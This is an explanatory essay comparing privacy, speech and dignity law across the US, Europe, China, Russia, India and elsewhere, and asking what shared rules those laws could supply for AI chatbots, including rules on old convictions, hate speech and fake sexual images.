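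In the United States, the user would probably get the answer. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that a state can't punish the press for accurately publishing a name from public court records, even the name of a rape victim. California's highest court had let a man sue a magazine for publicising his eleven-year-old hijacking conviction. In *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004), the same court concluded that this decision no longer stood after *Cox* and later cases, and rejected a similar claim over a television programme.

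State privacy laws don't fill the gap. California's law gives consumers a right to have companies delete their personal information, but the right doesn't cover information lawfully made public from government records. Other American rules regulate particular uses of a record. An employer needs an applicant's written permission to order a report from a background-check company, and many states let people seal old convictions. These rules may help the woman when she applies for a job, but they don't make the newspaper report unlawful.

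**China.** Companies can use lawfully public information within a reasonable scope unless the person refuses. They need her consent if the use would have a major effect on her rights, as it might when a landlord screens tenants. A national standard from 2020 also lists unpublished criminal records as sensitive. Chinese law therefore gives her some legal grounds against a chatbot company, although it is hard to predict how a court would apply it. In 2015, before the current law, Beijing courts rejected a man's claim that the search engine Baidu should stop linking his name to a former employer, and found no general right to be forgotten in Chinese law. None of these rules would stop the police from looking up her conviction.

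Brazil's Supreme Court rejected a general right to be forgotten in 2021, even though Brazilian lawmakers had used the GDPR as a model for their 2018 data protection law. The family of Aída Curi, a young woman murdered in 1958, had sued a broadcaster for re-enacting the crime on television decades later. The court ruled that the passage of time alone can't justify blocking the publication of true, lawfully obtained facts. It allowed judges to deal with abuses case by case, and it didn't decide whether search engines must remove links. Brazil does protect people with old convictions in another way, by generally leaving a conviction off police and court certificates once the person has served the sentence.

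Brazil's privacy statute resembles European law, but on this question its Supreme Court is closer to the U.S. Supreme Court. Someone who compared only the statutes would have expected it to be closer to European courts.

### What all four laws would support

The four legal systems do support several limits on how the chatbot handles the request, including that it shouldn't accuse the wrong person. This can happen because many people share a name and because models invent things. In 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway, which applies the GDPR, after ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. People can bring claims over false accusations in all four places, but they won't always win. That same year a court in the US state of Georgia dismissed a radio host's defamation suit over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement, partly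 because the journalist who received the statement hadn't believed it.

The chatbot also shouldn't break into a court database, illegally obtain sealed records, or help a user who wants to blackmail the woman. These limits are useful, and a developer could train a model to follow them everywhere with little risk of legal objection.

They don't settle what the user asked, though. Once the chatbot has found an accurate, lawfully published report about the right woman, European law gives her a good chance of having it left out of searches for her name, while American law protects those who repeat it. A model could decline everywhere without breaking the law, since none of the four jurisdictions requires a chatbot to look up convictions. But the fact that all four allow silence doesn't mean they agree it is right. American judges protect these reports because they think the public should be able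 to know what happens in its courts, and a developer who has the model decline is overriding that judgment in favor of Europe's.

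## How far has speech law converged?

Most countries have accepted the same treaty text on speech, whereas privacy laws grew similar through decades of borrowing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression in Article 19 and requires some limits on it in Article 20. By March 2026 it had 175 parties, including Oman, which had ratified it three months earlier, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). China signed the Covenant in 1998 but hasn't ratified it.

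Article 19 protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" ideas of all kinds, in any medium and across borders. A government may restrict that freedom only to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires governments to ban propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites "discrimination, hostility or violence".

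### The three-part test

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out a *three-part test* for whether a restriction on speech is compatible with Article 19. The restriction must be based on a law that is public and precise enough for people to know what they may say. It must serve one of the aims in Article 19. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so the government has to show a direct and immediate connection between the words and the threat, and use the least intrusive measure that would work.

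Two Canadian cases illustrate the last requirement. Quebec once required outdoor advertising to be only in French. The Committee found this went too far, because the province could have protected French without banning other languages. But it accepted Canada's decision to move a teacher out of the classroom after he published attacks on Jews, since Jewish children had a right to go to school without that hostility.

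People who apply the same test can still disagree about what is necessary. The Committee refuses to defer to governments on this question. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a similar test under a separate treaty, often allows governments some latitude, known as a *margin of appreciation*.

The Committee also can't enforce its conclusions. Only 116 countries let individuals complain to it, and the United States, India, Thailand and China aren't among them. In the two sessions covered by its latest annual report, it found violations in 71 of the 72 complaints it decided on the merits. Strong complaints are more likely to reach that stage, so this rate doesn't measure how often governments break the treaty. UN Geneva reports that a UN funding crisis forced the Committee to cancel a third session.

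### Who objected to the text

A country that ratifies the Covenant can attach a reservation or declaration that limits what it has agreed to. According to the Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017), 17 countries had done so for Article 20 by March 2017. Ten of the 17 addressed only the ban on war propaganda. Finland, for example, feared that such a ban could endanger freedom of expression.

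The American reservation covers all of Article 20. Under it, the article "does not authorize or require" any American law that would restrict speech protected by the US Constitution (*International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank). The United States also urged other countries to avoid restricting speech even where the Covenant permits it. The United Kingdom took a milder position, reserving the right not to pass any more laws on the subject.

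All but one of the 17 countries are Western democracies, and many of them wanted to restrict speech less than Article 20 requires. The exception, Thailand, made a declaration about war propaganda but none about its law against insulting the king. Russia objected only to the rules on which countries may join. A government that plans to restrict speech more than the Covenant allows has little reason to announce it in a reservation, so the list of reservations leaves out much of the disagreement.

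### Incitement in Ohio and Munich

In 1964, a Ku Klux Klan leader named Clarence Brandenburg told a filmed rally in Ohio that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), ruling that a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Stirring up racial hatred does not meet that standard by itself.

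Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group in a way that could disturb the public peace. Prosecutors don't need to show that violence was imminent. The section also bans publicly denying or downplaying the Holocaust. In 1994, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an order against Holocaust denial at a meeting in Munich where the British writer David Irving was due to speak. It reasoned that denial is a factual claim known to be false, so the constitutional protection for opinions doesn't cover it.

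More than a dozen other European countries ban Holocaust denial, as does Israel. But Europe has no general rule against denying historical atrocities. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's freedom of expression by convicting him for denying that the Armenian genocide was a genocide. The UN Committee's position is unclear. In 1996 it upheld France's conviction of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson, reasoning that the restriction protected Jews from antisemitism. In its 2011 comment, the Committee cites that case but rejects laws that punish opinions about historical facts in general.

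The UN has tried to define incitement more precisely. In October 2012, experts meeting in Morocco adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which appears in OHCHR's *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas para los Derechos* (2013), a report by the UN human rights office. The plan lists six factors for courts to weigh before they treat speech as a crime:

- the social and political context
- the speaker's standing with the audience
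- whether the speaker intended to incite
- the content and form of the speech
- how widely it spread
- how likely it was to cause harm, and how soon

If a popular preacher goes on the radio during ethnic riots and urges listeners to drive a minority out of town, all six factors favour prosecution. Most of them weigh against prosecuting a teenager who posts the same sentence to a dozen followers in a peaceful country.

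The Rabat Plan of Action is closer to *Brandenburg* than German law is, because it requires intent and a reasonable probability that the speech will lead to action. It still covers more speech than *Brandenburg* does, because the action can be discrimination or hostility as well as violence.

The plan was also meant to fix inconsistent national laws and enforcement. OHCHR's experts found that many countries had no ban on incitement to hatred, and that the existing bans used different terms and were often vague. Some covered race but not religion. Authorities often left serious incitement unpunished while using vague laws to persecute minorities. So two countries may both prohibit "incitement to hatred" even though one uses its law to protect a religious minority and the other uses it to jail members of that minority.

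### Religion, rulers and sexuality

The Rabat Plan recommends repealing blasphemy laws, and the Committee's comment rejects them unless they target the kind of incitement covered by Article 20. *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024), by the campaign group Humanists UK, counts 89 countries that still had such laws in late 2024 and 12 where blasphemy or apostasy (leaving one's religion) carries the death penalty.

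Some of these laws are nearly dormant. *Violating Rights*, a report by the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, counted 84 countries with criminal blasphemy laws in 2020 and found 732 reported incidents from 2014 to 2018. That averages fewer than two a year per country, but a few countries enforce their laws more often than that, and many cases go unreported.

European countries have both loosened and tightened restrictions on blasphemy. Irish voters removed the offence of blasphemy from their constitution in 2018. Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017, then banned the "inappropriate treatment" of religious texts in 2023 after a series of Quran burnings. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a fine on a woman who had suggested in a seminar that Muhammad was a paedophile. The court gave Austria a wide margin of appreciation to protect religious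 peace, which the UN Committee would probably not have done.

Laws against insulting rulers vary even more in their penalties. The Committee considers heads of state legitimate targets of criticism and has expressed concern about *lèse-majesté* laws, which punish insults to a monarch. Germany repealed its ban on insulting foreign heads of state after a comedian's obscene poem about Turkey's president caused a diplomatic row in 2016, but it still bans seriously disparaging its own president. Thailand punishes each insult to the king, queen, heir or regent with three to 15 years in prison. In 2024 a Thai appeal court sentenced a man to 50 years over Facebook posts. Later that year, the Constitutional Court dissolved the party that won the most seats in the last election for campaigning to amend the law.

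At least 63 countries have laws that limit expression on LGBTQ+ matters, according to figures from the federation ILGA World, reported in GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*. In 2024, a United Nations expert counted at least 60. These totals cover more than bans on "promoting" homosexuality, but such bans are spreading too. The Brussels Times' *'Alarming' rise in restrictions on LGBTQ rights around the world* reported new ones in Jordan, Kyrgyzstan and Uganda, and ILGA World's *Pride Month* adds Kazakhstan and Belarus.

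The Committee ruled against such a ban in 2012. In 2009, Irina Fedotova had displayed posters near a school in the Russian city of Ryazan, one of which said that homosexuality is normal. A court fined her under a regional law, and the Committee found that Russia had violated her freedom of expression. Russia passed a national law against "propaganda" of this kind to minors in 2013 and extended it to all ages in 2022. More countries have such laws now than in 2012, so national law on this subject is moving away from the Committee's interpretation of the treaty.

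### China regulates what the model writes

Most of these laws apply to people who say or publish something. China also has rules for the companies that provide AI models. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values". Their models must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the country's image, promotes ethnic hatred, or contains obscenity or harmful falsehoods. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, fix the problem (for instance by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities.

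China requires a security assessment for AI services that can influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical targets for this assessment. The model should refuse at least 95% of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of another set, which includes some questions about China's political system and history. So a developer can't meet the standard by making the model refuse every political question.

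Bans on obscenity and ethnic hatred are common in other countries too. But the Covenant contains no duty to protect a country's image, and under the Committee's comment, a state may not restrict a website merely because it criticises the government. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the conflict mainly affects Chinese developers, who must satisfy these rules at home and may want to serve users abroad with the same model.

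### What nearly everyone bans

Hardly any legal system permits sexual images of real children, serious threats of violence, fraud, or direct calls to attack someone. More than 170 countries have joined a UN protocol that requires them to criminalise child sexual abuse material. Bans on these four kinds of content give a developer a much firmer basis for a shared rule than laws on blasphemy or insult do. American law, which is the most protective of speech, also allows them.

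Laws against child sexual abuse material still differ on images that involve no real child. Britain bans sexual drawings of children, while Japan's law leaves out manga and animation. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images of this kind, though other American laws still cover obscene ones. This difference matters more for image-generating models than it did for photographers, because a model can produce such images without a real child.

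Countries define criminal threats differently. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show the sender consciously disregarded a substantial risk that the messages would come across as threatening violence. Russian law instead requires that the victim had reason to fear the threat would be carried out. Countries agree on punishing lies told to get someone's money, but not on punishing lies in general. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court protected a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor.

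The widest gap is over incitement to violence. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 covers some statements that glorify terrorism, and prosecutors don't have to show that an attack is imminent. Governments can also broaden what such laws cover. ILGA World reports that Russia has declared the LGBTI movement an "extremist organisation", raided dozens of clubs and charged people with extremism. If a developer trained a model to avoid "extremist content" as defined by national law, the model would refuse to help a gay couple in Russia advertise a party.

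### Six requests in six jurisdictions

Each cell in the table below gives the likely legal position of an adult who publishes the result in that jurisdiction (or, for the threat, sends it), along with the main law or case. "CC" means the country's criminal code. "Unclear" means the outcome depends on a vague term or on how officials use the law.

Besides *Brandenburg*, *Alvarez* and *Counterman*, the American cases are *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), which stopped New York from banning a film as "sacrilegious"; *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), which protected a crude parody of a preacher; and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors.

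| Request | United States | Germany | Russia | India | Thailand | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post denying the Holocaust | Lawful: *Alvarez* | Unlawful: CC § 130 | Unlawful: CC Art. 354.1 | Unclear: CC s. 196 (enmity between groups) | Unclear: Computer Crime Act s. 14 (false information) | Unclear: Cybersecurity Law (ethnic hatred) |
| A cartoon meant to insult a religion's founder | Lawful: *Burstyn* | Unclear: CC § 166 (only if it could disturb the peace) | Unlawful: CC Art. 148 | Unlawful: CC s. 299 | Unclear: CC s. 206 (sacred objects and places) | Unclear: CC Art. 250 (insults to ethnic minorities) |
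| A joke mocking the head of state | Lawful: *Hustler* | Unclear: CC § 90 (serious disparagement) | Unclear: Administrative Code Art. 20.1 ("indecent" disrespect) | Unclear: CC s. 356 (defamation) | Unlawful: CC s. 112 | Unclear: CC Art. 293 ("picking quarrels") |
| A leaflet telling teenagers that being gay is normal | Lawful: *Brown* | Lawful: Basic Law Art. 5 | Unlawful: Administrative Code Art. 6.21 | Lawful: Constitution Art. 19 | Lawful: Constitution s. 34 | Unclear: obscenity cases over gay fiction (ILGA World) |
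| An article urging a region to secede peacefully | Lawful: *Brandenburg* | Lawful: Basic Law Art. 5 | Unlawful: Administrative Code Art. 20.3.2 | Unlawful: Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act s. 13 | Unclear: CC s. 116 (sedition) | Unlawful: CC Art. 103 |
| A message threatening to kill a neighbour | Unlawful: *Counterman* | Unlawful: CC § 241 | Unlawful: CC Art. 119 | Unlawful: CC s. 351 | Unlawful: CC s. 392 | Unlawful: Public Security Administration Punishments Law |

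Only the threat has the same status in all six jurisdictions. The United States is the only country that permits everything else on the list. A country's political system is a poor predictor of what it bans. India and Russia both ban the cartoon and the article on secession, and Germany and Russia both ban Holocaust denial.

A third of the cells are unclear, which makes it hard to derive a model's rules from law. A Chinese comedian, for example, can't look up which jokes about the president count as "picking quarrels", and a developer who tried to follow such laws would have to guess what the police will tolerate. Laws this vague probably fail the first part of the three-part test.

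Laws are also especially likely to clash on these requests. Most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as help with a cover letter, is lawful in all six places, so the table doesn't show how often a model would run into such disagreements.

### A right to speak and a duty to assist

The American and German columns conflict much less for a model than they appear to. The US Constitution stops the government from punishing a Holocaust denier, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to write the denier's post. As with the question about an old conviction, a model can decline in both countries without breaking the law, and the American user can still write the post without help.

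According to the UN Human Rights Committee, international law requires states to respect freedom of expression and to protect people from private interference with it, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. The Committee adds that this freedom includes the freedom not to express an opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. Whether a chatbot's output counts as its developer's speech is unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does.

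Private companies sometimes have legal duties to their users. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that Facebook couldn't delete posts under its hate-speech rules without telling the users and giving them a chance to respond. But that case concerned posts users had already written, and a right to keep a post online is very different from a right to have a company draft it.

Many speech laws also apply only to public statements, while a conversation with a chatbot is usually private. The German ban on Holocaust denial covers public statements and meetings, and it has exceptions for teaching, research, art and reporting. Students in Berlin and Boston can both ask a model what deniers claim and why historians reject it. Developers can't count on private speech being exempt everywhere. In 2016, Thai authorities charged a woman under the *lèse-majesté* law over a one-word reply in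 a private chat. A court acquitted her four years later.

The privacy of a chat also makes the Rabat test hard for a model to apply. A judge assesses a speech after the fact, knowing who spoke, to whom, and in what circumstances. A model asked to sharpen an angry paragraph about migrants has the content and perhaps some sign of intent, but it usually can't tell whether the user is a senator or a novelist, or whether anyone else will read the paragraph. If the legal standard were copied into a value target, the model would therefore lack most of the facts needed to apply it.

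Refusal still has drawbacks. Article 19 protects people who seek and receive information as well as those who publish it, and the Committee warns against letting a few private media groups dominate what the public can read. Its comment predates chatbots, but the concern applies to them. If the leading models all refused to help with religious satire, satirists everywhere would lose a tool that other writers have, even though no government had censored anyone.

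The distinction between speaking and assisting also fails when the user wants the model's own answer. Suppose a 15-year-old in Russia asks a chatbot whether it is normal to be gay. The teenager isn't publishing anything, but the company is making a statement. A reassuring answer could count as propaganda under Russian law, though it is lawful in Germany. If the company had the model decline to answer in both countries, German teenagers would go without an answer because of a Russian law.

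## Does the shared word "dignity" name a shared value?

Judges often appeal to human dignity to explain why privacy or speech deserves protection. If legal systems share that deeper value, it might help a developer with questions that privacy and speech laws leave open. More than 160 national constitutions now use the word "dignity," including those of Germany, India, Iran and Russia.

### How the word spread

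For the Romans, *dignitas* mostly meant the respect due to someone of high rank, although Cicero also used it for a worth that all humans have because they can reason. A few constitutions mentioned human dignity in the early twentieth century, starting with Mexico's in 1917. Such mentions became common only after the Second World War.

The first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, states that everyone is born "free and equal in dignity and rights". *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (McCrudden, 2008) traces how the word "dignity" got there. The Canadian lawyer John Humphrey wrote the first draft without it. The French jurist René Cassin added the word, which Humphrey thought contributed nothing. Eleanor Roosevelt defended it as an explanation of why people have rights at all.

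People from countries with incompatible ideologies drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain advised negotiators to agree on which practices to forbid, such as torture, without trying to agree on why they were wrong. The drafters used the word "dignity" in place of a theory of human rights. A Catholic could take it to mean that God made humans in his image, and a socialist that people should have decent pay and housing.

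West Germany gave the word more legal force in Article 1 of its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, which makes human dignity "inviolable" and obliges all public authorities to respect and protect it. The German drafters argued about whether to base dignity on natural law, and they too left the question open.

According to an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE, people writing constitutions chose provisions from the Declaration, and constitutions adopted after 1948 became more similar to it. Constitutional Design Group's *Human Dignity* (2011) found that about 70% of the constitutions in force in 2000 mentioned human dignity.

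That figure includes any explicit mention of dignity, so the constitutions of India and Iran are counted the same as Germany's, with its Article 1. India's preamble refers to "the dignity of the individual", while Iran's constitution refers to man's "exalted dignity" and to a freedom that comes with responsibility before God.

### A thin core

McCrudden finds three ideas that everyone who uses the word "dignity" seems to accept: every human being has worth simply by being human, other people must respect that worth, and the state exists for the sake of the individual rather than the other way round. Courts in many countries have relied on these ideas.

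A developer could base a few firm rules on this core. For example, a model shouldn't write propaganda that calls an ethnic group subhuman, or help officials plan forced labour. The core also rules out some once-popular political doctrines, including scientific racism.

But McCrudden found no common view of what the core requires beyond that. German judges treat dignity as absolute, while French and Israeli judges weigh it against other interests. Canada's Supreme Court upheld a ban on hate propaganda partly because it attacks people's dignity. McCrudden thinks that argument would fail in the US Supreme Court. An Israeli judge cautiously suggested that a show in which a man wrestled an alligator humiliated the alligator.

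Borrowing another country's case law didn't remove these differences. After communism ended, Hungary's Constitutional Court drew heavily on German decisions. In the German cases, a person with dignity belongs to a community that may limit their freedom, but the Hungarian court, at least until 1998, used dignity mainly to shield individuals from the state.

More recent research reaches a similar conclusion. Canopy Forum's *Dignity in Judgment* (2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Andrea Pin on dignity in five jurisdictions. Pin found that courts increasingly use the concept, but that one coherent meaning is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to identify. The most common secular meaning is autonomy, or control over one's own life. The reviewer, Gideon Sapir, objects that almost every law restricts somebody's autonomy, so a right this broad would let judges review nearly everything and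 would fail to separate important interests from passing whims. A model trained to respect dignity in this sense would have a similar problem, since nearly every refusal hinders something the user wants to do.

### Can you consent to an indignity?

Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, made his living in nightclubs, where customers threw him onto an air mattress while he wore protective gear. A town near Paris banned the show. France's highest administrative court upheld the ban in 1995 because it found that the show violated human dignity. Wackenheim complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the ban had put him out of work, and that having a job gave him dignity. In *Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the Committee sided with France.

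Both sides appealed to dignity, but they meant different things. Rao (2011), in *Three Concepts of Dignity in Constitutional Law*, separates the meanings that courts tend to mix:

- **Inherent worth** belongs to everyone equally, whatever they do with their lives. It mostly requires the state to leave people alone, and it favours Wackenheim.
- **Substantive dignity** requires people to live up to a standard set by the community, such as modesty or self-control. A government can enforce this standard against a person's own wishes, as the French town did.
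- **Recognition** requires others to show respect. It supports laws against hate speech, and some American courts relied on it when they held that civil unions were not enough for gay couples.

Suppose Wackenheim had asked a chatbot to design a poster for his show. A model following the first concept would help him, and one following the second would decline. The third could support either answer, because helping would show respect for his choice, but other people with dwarfism might find the poster degrading. An instruction to "respect human dignity" therefore doesn't determine whether the model should help. The developer would have to choose a concept, and Rao argues that judges face the same choice. She aims to defend a concept that fits American constitutional traditions, which a French court has no reason to share.

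### Opposite rulings

The EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether countries in a single market must share a conception of dignity. A company called Omega ran a laser-tag arena in Bonn where players "killed" each other by firing at sensors on their jackets. The German authorities banned the game as an affront to human dignity. Omega replied that the game was lawful in other EU countries, and that Germany could restrict trade to protect dignity only if it relied on a conception of dignity that all EU countries shared.

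In *Omega* (2004), the court rejected that argument. It accepted dignity as a principle of EU law but let Germany apply its own stricter view, without requiring other countries to ban the game. The ruling gives some support for applying the same principle differently in different countries. It gives weaker support for letting a government add whatever it likes in the name of dignity, because the German ban still had to be a proportionate limit on trade.

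Courts also disagree about what dignity requires in more serious matters, such as abortion. In 1975, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that had decriminalised abortion in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy. It reasoned that human life has dignity wherever it exists, whether or not the individual is aware of that dignity. In 2023, Mexico's Supreme Court ruled that penalties for abortion before 12 weeks violate dignity because they take away a woman's control over her body and her future. *Developments in Dignity Law, 2020-2026* (Daly and May, 2026) summarises the Mexican case and notes that the court also rejected paternalistic limits on the decision.

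The practical difference between the two countries is now smaller than these rulings suggest. Since the 1990s, Germany hasn't punished abortions in the first 12 weeks if the woman has had counselling, though they generally remain unlawful. But the disagreement over whose dignity should prevail remains. If a user asks whether an abortion at ten weeks violates human dignity, a model can accurately report that courts have given opposite answers. A developer who wants the model to endorse one answer needs an argument that doesn't rely on the shared word "dignity".

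### Did McCrudden pick the hard cases?

In a reply also titled *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, the American legal scholar Carozza (2008) accepts that courts disagree about abortion, euthanasia, pornography and hate speech. He thinks it would be astonishing if they didn't, since societies already disagree about these subjects. When a norm works well, people take it for granted and seldom go to court over it, so a survey of contested rulings will miss much of the agreement. McCrudden concedes that his examples might be outliers or unusually hard cases.

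Carozza also considers the core more useful than McCrudden allows. In many countries the urgent problems are torture, disappearances and killings by the police, and the core clearly condemns all three. He suggests reading the other articles of the Universal Declaration as a more detailed account of what dignity requires. This reading would let a developer add rules on matters such as slavery and fair trials.

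His example of agreement beyond the core is the death penalty, where he finds judges' use of dignity much less incoherent. South Africa's Constitutional Court relied partly on dignity when it abolished the death penalty in 1995. Japan's constitution also refers to the dignity of the individual, but Japan still executes prisoners.

Carozza thinks countries can apply the same general principle and reach different results that are all faithful to it. That may be a good account of how courts in different countries can learn from each other, but it doesn't help a developer who needs one answer. If Germany's ban on Omega's game and another country's permission are both faithful to dignity, dignity can't determine which one a model should follow.

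He is more convincing when he asks how courts handle less disputed questions. He says neither scholar has answered this. A suitable test case is a specific wrong that many countries have recently had to address, including some whose constitutions never mention dignity.

### Fake sexual images under five sets of laws

Suppose a man gives an image generator an ordinary photograph of a colleague, asks for a realistic picture of her having sex, and plans to post it online. The table compares the main laws on such images of adults. Laws on images of children are stricter.

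| Jurisdiction | What is banned | Who is liable | How fast platforms must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Take It Down Act, 2025) | Publishing a realistic fake without consent, if it causes harm or the publisher intends harm; some threats to publish | The person who publishes or threatens; platforms that fail to remove it | Within 48 hours of a valid request |
| EU (2024 directive on violence against women; Digital Services Act) | Making and then publishing a fake without consent, if serious harm is likely | The person who makes and publishes it; platforms that fail to act | "Expeditiously", with no fixed number of hours |
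| UK (law of England and Wales; Online Safety Act) | Creating, requesting or sharing a fake without consent | The creator, the person who asks for it and the sharer; platforms that breach their safety duties | 48 hours, under a plan the government announced in February 2026 |
| South Korea (sexual crimes act, amended 2024) | Making, sharing, possessing or viewing a fake made against the person's will | Anyone who does any of these; platforms that fail to act | Without delay after a report |
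| India (Information Technology Act and 2026 rules) | Publishing sexually explicit material online | The publisher; platforms can lose their legal immunity | Within two hours of a complaint |

EU member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law. In May 2026, EU negotiators also agreed to ban AI systems designed to make these images or sold without reasonable safeguards against them, and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. That rule applies directly to developers, while the American act applies mainly to the people who post the images and the platforms that host them.

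All five sets of laws condemn what the man plans to do, but their agreement doesn't depend on the word "dignity" or on a common reason. The US Constitution never uses the word, and British law has no general dignity clause. The American, British and Korean laws treat the lack of consent as central. India's main provision is an obscenity law, so it can also apply when everyone in the picture agreed to its publication.

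The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term *incompletely theorised agreement* for when people agree on a result but not on the reasons for it. McCrudden considered whether this could explain the dignity cases and rejected the idea, because courts in those cases disagree about the results too. Sunstein's term fits these image laws much better.

The laws still differ on the part of the plan that involves the model. If the man makes the picture and keeps it to himself, he commits an offence in England and South Korea, but not under the American act or the EU directive's rule on fakes. The laws also define a sexual image differently. English law can cover a fake of the colleague in her underwear, while the American act requires nudity or sexual conduct. The social network X blocked its Grok chatbot from making such pictures only in places where they are illegal. A crude cartoon of a naked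 politician generally falls outside the American and English laws, which cover only fakes that look real.

### Writing the rule

A developer can still get a usable rule from this: the model should not make realistic nude or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. This rule goes further than the American act because it applies before anyone publishes the image. The reason for going further is fairly strong. In all five places, the picture is the main thing the man needs to commit an offence, and the model can't know whether he will keep it private.

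Every jurisdiction lets the model decline, as with the question about an old conviction. But refusing here doesn't override any legal system's deliberate choice, because none of the laws in the table protects the man's plan to post the picture.

Consent is harder to build into a model because a user may say that the woman in the photograph is herself, and the model usually can't check. The developer could make the model refuse to generate any sexual images of real people, which would protect the colleague but turn away adults who want pictures of themselves. Legal agreement on non-consensual images doesn't justify that broader ban, so the developer would have to defend it as a precaution.

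The same agreement also supports helping victims. If the colleague finds the picture online and asks a chatbot how to get it removed, the model should help her wherever she lives, but the details of its advice have to depend on the country. An American can cite a 48-hour removal deadline and an Indian a two-hour one, while a user in France needs to know that EU law sets no fixed number of hours.

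## When is agreement among legal systems evidence about values?

The United States, the EU, England, South Korea and India all condemn posting a fake sexual picture of a colleague, and most people would take this as some sign that the rule is right. The argument for a shared value target similarly infers that a norm is probably sound because legal systems agree on it. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right. His result implies that legal agreement can be very strong evidence, but only under conditions that much of the world's law doesn't meet.

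### The jury theorem

Condorcet imagined judges voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each judge has the same chance *p* of being right and decides independently. If the number of judges *n* is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

According to the *jury theorem*, if independent judges are each more often right than wrong, their majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. The chance that the majority is right is the total chance of every outcome in which more than half the judges are right. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 such judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

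The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single judge when each judge is usually wrong. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. So a large majority of legal systems can be almost certainly wrong if most of them tend to get that kind of question wrong. This has probably happened with slavery. The legal philosopher Waldron acknowledges in *Foreign Law and the Modern Ius Gentium* (2005) that slavery was plainly part of the law that ancient nations had in common.

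The size of the majority also matters. Suppose 11 judges are each right 60% of the time. If they split six to five, the result is no better evidence than one judge's opinion, because the other ten votes cancel out. If they all agree, and we had no view beforehand, the chance that they are wrong is about 1%. Under the theorem's assumptions, a nearly universal ban on death threats is therefore much stronger evidence than a rule that slightly more than half of countries accept.

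### Countries as jurors

In *The Law of Other States*, the American law professors Posner and Sunstein (2006) applied the theorem to foreign law. They argued that if a large majority of well-motivated states make a decision because they share a belief, the belief is probably correct. This holds only if the states judge on their own information, are similar in relevant ways, and decide independently rather than copy one another. Based on these conditions, Posner and Sunstein gave qualified support to American state courts' practice of consulting each other's rulings and raised questions about the US Supreme Court's use of foreign law.

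The earlier working paper, Sunstein and Posner (2006), referred to a widespread "practice", while the published article refers to a belief. The difference affects how we count the laws on fake sexual images. All five support a rule against posting the picture, but only four support the belief that consent is what matters, because India's main provision is an obscenity law.

**Own information.** Sweden had no national data privacy law to copy in 1973, so its lawmakers had to rely on their own view of what computers were doing to people's records. Speech laws often draw on painful national experience. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial reflects what followed from Nazi propaganda, and American free-speech doctrine developed after courts had jailed people for opposing the First World War. The word "dignity" meets this condition poorly. Many constitution-writers took it from the Universal Declaration,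 so its presence in a constitution is little evidence of what that country learned.

**Relevant similarity.** Gyms in Lima and Lisbon both hold their members' phone numbers and could make money by selling them, so a privacy rule that works in one city may well work in the other. Rules about speech are harder to carry from one country to another. Germany could be right to ban Holocaust denial without this being a good reason for Brazil to do so. Germany's history gives it information of its own but also makes its situation less like Brazil's, so what helps a country meet that condition can make it harder to meet this one. In dignity cases, courts may not even be addressing the same question, as the German and Mexican abortion rulings showed.

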